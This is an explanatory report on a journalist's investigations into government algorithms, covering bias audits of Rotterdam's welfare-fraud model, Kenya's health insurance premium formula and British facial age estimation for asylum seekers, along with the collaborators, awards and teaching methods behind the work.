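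The extra investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. Nobody has explained the reversal. Chance may account for part of it, because the pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and the model flagged only some of them. It is also unclear how the city compared the model with its staff. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center writes that a human reviewed each application alongside the model.

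Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the project wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The city had also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, reasonably pointed out that dropping the model meant going back to the caseworkers' process. That is a good reason to examine the caseworkers too, but it only weakly supports keeping a model that had just performed no better than they did.

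Critics had opposed the project from the start. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, said in March 2022 that the experiment affected fundamental rights and should end. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. However, Smart Check looked for all incorrect applications, not just fraudulent ones, so the fraud rate understates how many there were to find.

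Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that reweighting might help migrants overall but leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off. The wider gap for parents supports his general point, but the team could not test his examples because the city's totals covered only one trait at a time. More fundamentally, he objected to a government using past data to judge what its citizens will do, a concern that bias testing could not resolve. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, later said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

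### Kenya's health insurance premiums

The Kenyan algorithm sets how much people pay for health insurance instead of selecting them for investigation. More than 80 percent of Kenya's workers are in the informal sector, and few have official income or tax records. Informal workers could join the old health insurance voluntarily for a flat fee. They must now enrol and pay 2.75 percent of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month.

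The Social Health Authority estimates that income with a proxy means test, which infers what a household lives on from visible facts such as its roof or toilet. The method goes back to work at the World Bank in the 1990s. Kenya's version uses 43 variables and a linear regression:

log(consumption per person) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Consumption is the value of everything a household uses, which people tend to report more reliably than income. Each x is a fact about the household, such as whether it owns a radio, and each b is its weight. The authority's data scientists fitted the weights to a 2021 government survey of 17,000 households, separately for towns and the countryside.

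The reporters never obtained the weights. Africa Uncensored, the Kenyan partner, requested the details in August 2025, and the authority ignored the request until the national ombudsman ordered a reply. In November the authority named the survey and released the formula and the list of variables. Lighthouse Reports explains that the team got the survey from the national statistics bureau, fitted the formula to 80 percent of the households and tested the result on the other 20 percent. Fitting the same formula to the same data should give nearly the same weights, unless the authority took further steps it did not disclose. The survey also recorded each household's actual consumption, so the reporters could measure the model's errors directly.

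Their model overestimated the consumption of 80 percent of the poorest households and got 16 percent right. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60 percent of the wealthiest. It placed about four in ten of the poorest 40 percent of households above that group.

Much of this follows from the method. A regression gives households with the same visible characteristics the same prediction, close to their average, which is too high for the poorest among them. The rural model explained 46 percent of the variation in consumption, so for a household living on half the typical amount, it would predict, on average, about 73 percent of that amount (0.5 to the power 0.46), making the premium some 45 percent too high. Individual errors can be much larger. An elderly farming couple in Murang'a County told surveyors that they sometimes skipped meals, but their premium under the model would be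 more than 2.5 times what it should be, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio.

Officials knew about the problem. David Khaoya, who worked on the system early on, told Mukami, Kirigia and three colleagues, including Geiger, that the government had prioritized assessing the wealthy correctly. He reasoned that a rich person with a low bill would never complain, while a poor person with a high bill would have a reason to contest it. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs*, published on May 4, 2026, goes further and describes the system as designed to overcharge the poorest. Khaoya's account shows that the government accepted this outcome, but not that it was the goal. Contesting a bill did not always help. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant, appealed through an automated line, which turned her down without giving a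 reason.

The consulting firm IDinsight had warned the authority just before the 2024 launch that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". In its report, the firm proposed sorting households first into broad income tiers and then into narrower bands. According to Mukami and colleagues, IDinsight found that its adjustments made predictions for low-income households 7 percent more accurate. When the Lighthouse team rebuilt the adjusted version, the share of households in the correct band fell from 54 to 47 percent. It is unclear why the two results differ or which version the authority runs.

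The authority did not answer the team's detailed questions, but it defended itself publicly two days after publication. People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) reports the authority's argument that the old insurance was harder on the poor, since someone earning 10,000 shillings a month paid 500, or 5 percent. This is a fair point, because the new system would have to overestimate that person's income by more than 80 percent to charge them more than the old one did. But informal workers could decline to join the old insurance.

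The authority added that 92 percent of the informal households it had assessed pay 850 shillings or less. This does not show that the bills are correct, because a premium of 850 shillings corresponds to an income of about 31,000 a month, and a household that earns a third of that would be paying nearly three times what it should. The audit is also limited because it used households from the survey, whereas real applicants fill in an online form and may misreport their circumstances. It did not test whether another way of setting premiums would work better.

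### Estimating age at the British border

In Britain the team had neither a model nor individual records. The Home Office, the interior ministry, plans to use facial age estimation on asylum seekers who say they are children. The software predicts a person's age from an image of their face. If officials wrongly treat a child as an adult, the child may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and can face detention and removal.

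The Home Office had tested seven algorithms internally and refused a request for the results, saying it needed a "safe space" for debate. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* is based on a leaked April 2025 report on those tests. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the tests used 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs. The best-performing system estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. Its average error was twice as large for males from Sub-Saharan Africa as for other groups, and was 4.6 years for girls from the region.

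The software tended to make minors look older, and an error of 4.6 years could make a 14-year-old appear to be an adult. That figure is an average of overestimates and underestimates, so the software did not add 4.6 years to every girl's age. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group whose age officials questioned in 2025, at 36 percent, according to The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (2026).

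The leaked report does not name the best system, so it is unclear whether it belongs to Cognitec, the German company whose algorithm the Home Office chose. The team therefore also analysed Cognitec's results in public tests by the US standards agency NIST. As in Rotterdam, the reporters found the numbers in the code behind a web page's charts. Cognitec's algorithm classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults when given good photographs from immigration offices, and more than two thirds when given webcam pictures taken at the border. The Home Office's first-encounter photographs were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people, so the border result is probably the better guide.

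Officials could set the cut-off above 18 to protect more children, but this would also treat more adults as children. Lighthouse found that a higher cut-off also increases the relative disparity. With a cut-off of 18, West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as Eastern European 16-year-olds to be misclassified, and with a cut-off of 24 they were more than ten times as likely. The larger ratio is not an argument against the higher cut-off, which can still leave far fewer children misclassified in both groups.

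The Home Office replied that the software is an "assistive tool" that gives immigration officers more information and "does not replace or overrule human judgement". It said officers will treat a person as a child when there is doubt, until a further assessment. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its testing. Cognitec said that every algorithm that NIST tests shows demographic bias, and that the bias in its own algorithm is low for that algorithm's level of accuracy.

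Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch found the Home Office's assurance unconvincing because people tend to trust a computer's answer over their own judgement. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the ministry's scientific committee on age assessment, suspects ministers disbanded the committee in July 2025 because its members would have been "quite damning" about the software. He offered no direct evidence of this motive, and the Home Office says the technology called for different expertise.

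Working without the software, officers wrongly classified 755 children as adults in 2025, according to Home Office figures cited in Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*. The leaked tests measured the algorithms alone, so they can't show whether officers would make fewer such mistakes with the software. The Home Office plans to start using it at the border in 2027. As of October 2026, the department had not published its impact assessments, according to Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood*, a campaign page calling for their release.

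## Collaborators, media partners, awards and teaching

At Lighthouse Reports, Geiger works in teams, and other outlets publish most of what the teams find. The newsroom says it gathers editors and tools around a topic and lends them to journalists elsewhere. *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts more than 200 partner outlets in the newsroom's first six years. Media partners provided only €14,427 of its roughly €2.5 million income in 2025. They mainly contribute reporters, editors and an audience.

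### How the team divided the Rotterdam series

For the Rotterdam investigation, Lighthouse led the records requests and the testing of the algorithm, then spent six months with a team at the American magazine WIRED turning the results into four stories. One explained the algorithm and the audit, and another followed people the city had investigated. The third was about Denmark. Annika Jacobsen, who headed the data-mining unit at the national benefits agency there, told a reporter, "I am here to catch cheaters." According to Lighthouse Reports, Copenhagen selected only 13 percent of the cases her unit flagged for further investigation. The fourth covered the companies that sell such systems, from IBM and Accenture to small firms in the Netherlands and Serbia. The team had audited only Rotterdam's model, so the Danish and business stories relied on interviews and other reporting.

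Lighthouse and Vers Beton, a local outlet, spent months finding people in Rotterdam who would talk. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the team's own account, calls this just as difficult as obtaining the technical material. Reporters visited community centres and welfare lawyers and searched Facebook groups for claimants. Many people were afraid to speak, some because the city had already suspended their benefits. After the tests showed that single mothers with a migration background scored especially high, three reporters from Lighthouse and Vers Beton spent weeks sitting in on informal mothers' groups.

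Nobody can try every combination of 315 inputs, so the data reporters based their test profiles partly on the lives of people their colleagues had interviewed, which made the profiles more realistic. The reporters also looked for people who matched high-scoring profiles, so the people in the stories illustrate the audit more than they confirm it.

Rotterdam also investigated people picked at random and by theme, so being investigated did not prove that the algorithm had flagged someone. To find out, the reporters asked claimants to request their scores and inputs under the GDPR. The reply to one man, whom WIRED calls Oran, showed that the model had counted his mental health struggles towards his score.

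Two Dutch partners covered other parts of the story. Follow the Money, an investigative news site, and its data team looked at how basic design choices had made the model unfit for its purpose. VPRO Argos made a radio report about the investigation itself and the need for more journalists to examine algorithms.

Before publication, Dhruv Mehrotra, an investigative data reporter at WIRED, looked for weaknesses in the methodology. Lighthouse Reports also thanks ten named outside reviewers, including the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University. They were well qualified to check the tests, but not entirely detached from the subject. One came from Amnesty Netherlands and another from AlgorithmWatch, a German digital rights organisation. The published story quotes a third, Margaret Mitchell, on the model's poor accuracy. The team gave Rotterdam three weeks to respond to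 the methodology and results, while reporters often allow only days or hours.

### Colleagues and shared bylines

Justin-Casimir Braun, a data reporter at Lighthouse, worked with Geiger on the Rotterdam and Amsterdam investigations. According to Braun's Pulitzer Center biography, *Justin-Casimir Braun*, he came from AlgorithmWatch and had documented human rights violations against migrants on the Balkan route. Eva Constantaras, Lighthouse's data editor, and Htet Aung also worked on the Rotterdam investigation. Aung does not appear on Lighthouse's June 2026 staff list.

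Daniel Howden, another member of the Rotterdam team, is a founder of Lighthouse and now its managing director. He started at Reuters and later reported from abroad for British publications such as the Guardian and the Economist, according to the European Press Prize's *Daniel Howden*.

The story about Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model appeared in MIT Technology Review on June 11, 2025. Geiger and Braun wrote it with the magazine's Eileen Guo.

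In Kenya, the partners were Africa Uncensored and the Guardian. Mukami and colleagues are, in byline order, Purity Mukami, Joy Kirigia, Geiger, Tomas Statius and Naipanoi Lepapa. Statius is an investigative reporter at Lighthouse. Before joining Lighthouse, he led the reporting on the Moruroa Files, an investigation into the fallout from French nuclear tests in Polynesia, according to the European Press Prize's *Tomas Statius*.

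Outside the algorithm stories, Geiger has worked repeatedly with Crofton Black, an investigations editor at Lighthouse who specialises in surveillance and military contracting. Both worked on the phone-tracking investigation and the earlier story about a private jet and a spyware network.

### Awards

The Philip Meyer Journalism Award honours the best use of social science methods in journalism. Investigative Reporters and Editors, an American association, announced in January 2024 that the Rotterdam series had taken third place for 2023 (IRE, 2024). The Markup won with an investigation of unequal internet service, and Bloomberg News came second with one on British power companies. The claim in Geiger's speaker biography for the conference DataFest that the investigation "won" the award is therefore wrong.

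IRE awarded the prize to a team of 24 people, listing Geiger first, from Lighthouse, WIRED, Vers Beton and the local broadcaster Open Rotterdam. It does not credit Follow the Money or Argos. The judges stressed how rarely newsrooms get to see this kind of code. They also said the algorithm targeted people by their native language. The tests give this some support. People who spoke a language besides Dutch were over-represented by a factor of 1.4 among those with high scores, although Turkish speakers were under-represented.

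Lighthouse, as an organisation, received two more honours for *Suspicion Machines* on consecutive days in September 2024. On September 26 the jury of IJ4EU (2024), a fund for cross-border investigative journalism in Europe, gave the investigation an honourable mention and praised its methodology. Three other investigations each won the €5,000 prize.

On September 27, Access Info Europe (2024), which campaigns for the right to government information, gave Lighthouse its first Impact Award. The award covered reporting in the Netherlands, Denmark, France, Serbia, Spain and Sweden. Geiger said that earlier investigations had relied on algorithms' outputs, whereas his team also wanted the code, training data and model files. "Government agencies resisted us at every turn," he said. This slightly overstates the resistance, since Rotterdam had released its source code voluntarily.

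The European Press Prize has shortlisted Geiger's work twice for its Investigative Reporting Award, for "Flight of the Predator" in 2023 and *Surveillance Secrets* in 2026, but neither won. The prize's *Shortlist 2023* (2023) names him as one of six reporters on "Flight of the Predator", which reported that a jet linked to an Israeli spyware tycoon carried surveillance technology from the EU to a Sudanese militia. Lighthouse published it with Inside Story, Haaretz and Mediapart.

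The European Press Prize's *Shortlist 2026* (2026) lists Geiger first among the 32 journalists credited on *Surveillance Secrets*. The other names are mostly ordered by newsroom and alphabetically, so his position probably reflects his role. One comment in the European Press Prize's *Jury Report 2026* (2026) calls the investigation easy to follow despite its disturbing findings, and highlights the "breathtaking impunity" of the executives behind the tracking.

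The Amsterdam investigation seems to have won no awards in its first year. Lighthouse's annual report lists 17 awards and nominations for 2025, none of them for that story.

### What Geiger teaches other reporters

Geiger recorded a masterclass, *Tips and Tools on Investigating Government Use of AI*, for the Global Investigative Journalism Network. He advises reporters to start with a government process that may rely on automation, such as deciding who gets benefits. He then recommends making targeted requests for documents and data about the system and finding sources inside the institutions that use it.

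The team's account of the Rotterdam investigation describes how the reporters targeted their requests. They usually started by asking an agency's press office whether it used machine learning, what the system was called and what kinds of data went into it. If the agency seemed unwilling to help, they asked for technical documents first and left the code and data for later. A series of small requests can give reporters enough for a story even if the agency never releases the code, while a broad request gives the agency procedural grounds for delay.

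The account also ranks the material by how hard it is to get:

| Difficulty | Material |
|---|---|
| Easy | Caseworker handbooks, privacy impact assessments |
| Medium | Lists of inputs, performance evaluations, technical documentation |
| Hard | Source code, the finished model |
| Very hard | Training data |

Agencies usually object that disclosure would help fraudsters. The team calls this "completely baseless" for the algorithms it investigated, because most of the inputs were things people can't easily change. That is a good answer for age, the most influential input in Rotterdam, but less convincing for how often someone had emailed the city, which a claimant could change once they knew it mattered.

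Another lesson was to negotiate while a formal appeal is under way. Rotterdam agreed at one point to create artificial training data for the team, and at another to let the reporters run tests on an offline computer in its basement, but it backed out both times. The reporters kept filing new requests to show that they would not give up. At the appeal hearing in September 2022, the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF, which suggests that the question was new to the committee. Days later, the city agreed to hand over the model file. The team strongly believes it would never have got the model without the informal talks, but the timing suggests that the hearing mattered at least as much.

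The team also admits that it lost months to badly phrased requests, and it wishes it had brought in local newsrooms earlier. It warns that explaining a complicated algorithm can crowd out the rest of a story. In Spain, where the reporters had less technical access, they wrote about the caseworkers who used the algorithms every day.

Geiger helped present a more general method at the 2025 Global Investigative Journalism Conference. *Cracking the Black Box* (Ilagan, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of investigation. In a "glass box" investigation, reporters use records requests and sources to learn how a model works, usually a fairly simple one that a government runs. In a "black box" investigation, they test a system from outside, usually a company's. In one such test in the Philippines, 20 researchers tried to book rides on the app Grab every hour from 6 a.m. to midnight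 for a week, on ten routes across Metro Manila. The rides always included a surge fee.

For glass-box work, the slides list places to look for bias: the inputs, the training data, the type of model, its results and accuracy for different groups, and how an agency uses it. They also include what appears to be the Swedish investigation, in which a source directed the reporters to a buried report by the agency's auditor. If so, the reporters got the data for the Swedish audit through a tip as well as a records request.

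Geiger also helped design the AI Spotlight Series, a free training programme from the Pulitzer Center, which had earlier funded his fellowship. The journalist Karen Hao leads the series, which has separate courses for beginners, reporters who already cover AI, and editors. The course for experienced reporters takes six hours over a week, covers records requests and ways to investigate bias, and ends with participants pitching stories. By November 2025 the series had reached nearly 3,000 journalists in seven languages, according to the Pulitzer Center (2025). That total covers the work of several coaches, so it doesn't show how many people Geiger taught.

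He led one of its sessions at the 2024 African Investigative Journalism Conference. He also gave a talk on the Rotterdam algorithm, "The Keys to the Algorithm", at the Centre for Investigative Journalism's summer conference.

### How others have used the Rotterdam material

The team published its scripts, test results and synthetic data on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Lighthouse Reports also keeps a version for workshops. The best-known reuse for a general audience is probably *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a 2023 website by Sam Lavigne that lets visitors change a person's details and see how the model's score changes. It also exists as a physical installation. V2_ (2025), an art centre in Rotterdam, included it in an exhibition about the consequences of sorting people by algorithm. The Eyebeam Center for the Future of Journalism was among the funders.

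The site runs on the city's actual model, so visitors can see how one trait affects one person's score. One person's result is a poor guide to how the model treats a whole group, because the same change can affect one person far more than the average, as it did for Pepita Ceelie. A visitor who tries a single profile could easily misjudge how much gender mattered.

For the 2025 Delft thesis, Versluis reused the synthetic data, the scripts and the 13 test profiles to look for fairer ways to train such a model. Versluis retrained the model and also grouped the artificial people by similar characteristics to see whether high-risk people would cluster together. Risk scores did not differ clearly between the clusters. The model may have given high scores to many different kinds of people, or the synthetic data may have lost some of the patterns in the real records.
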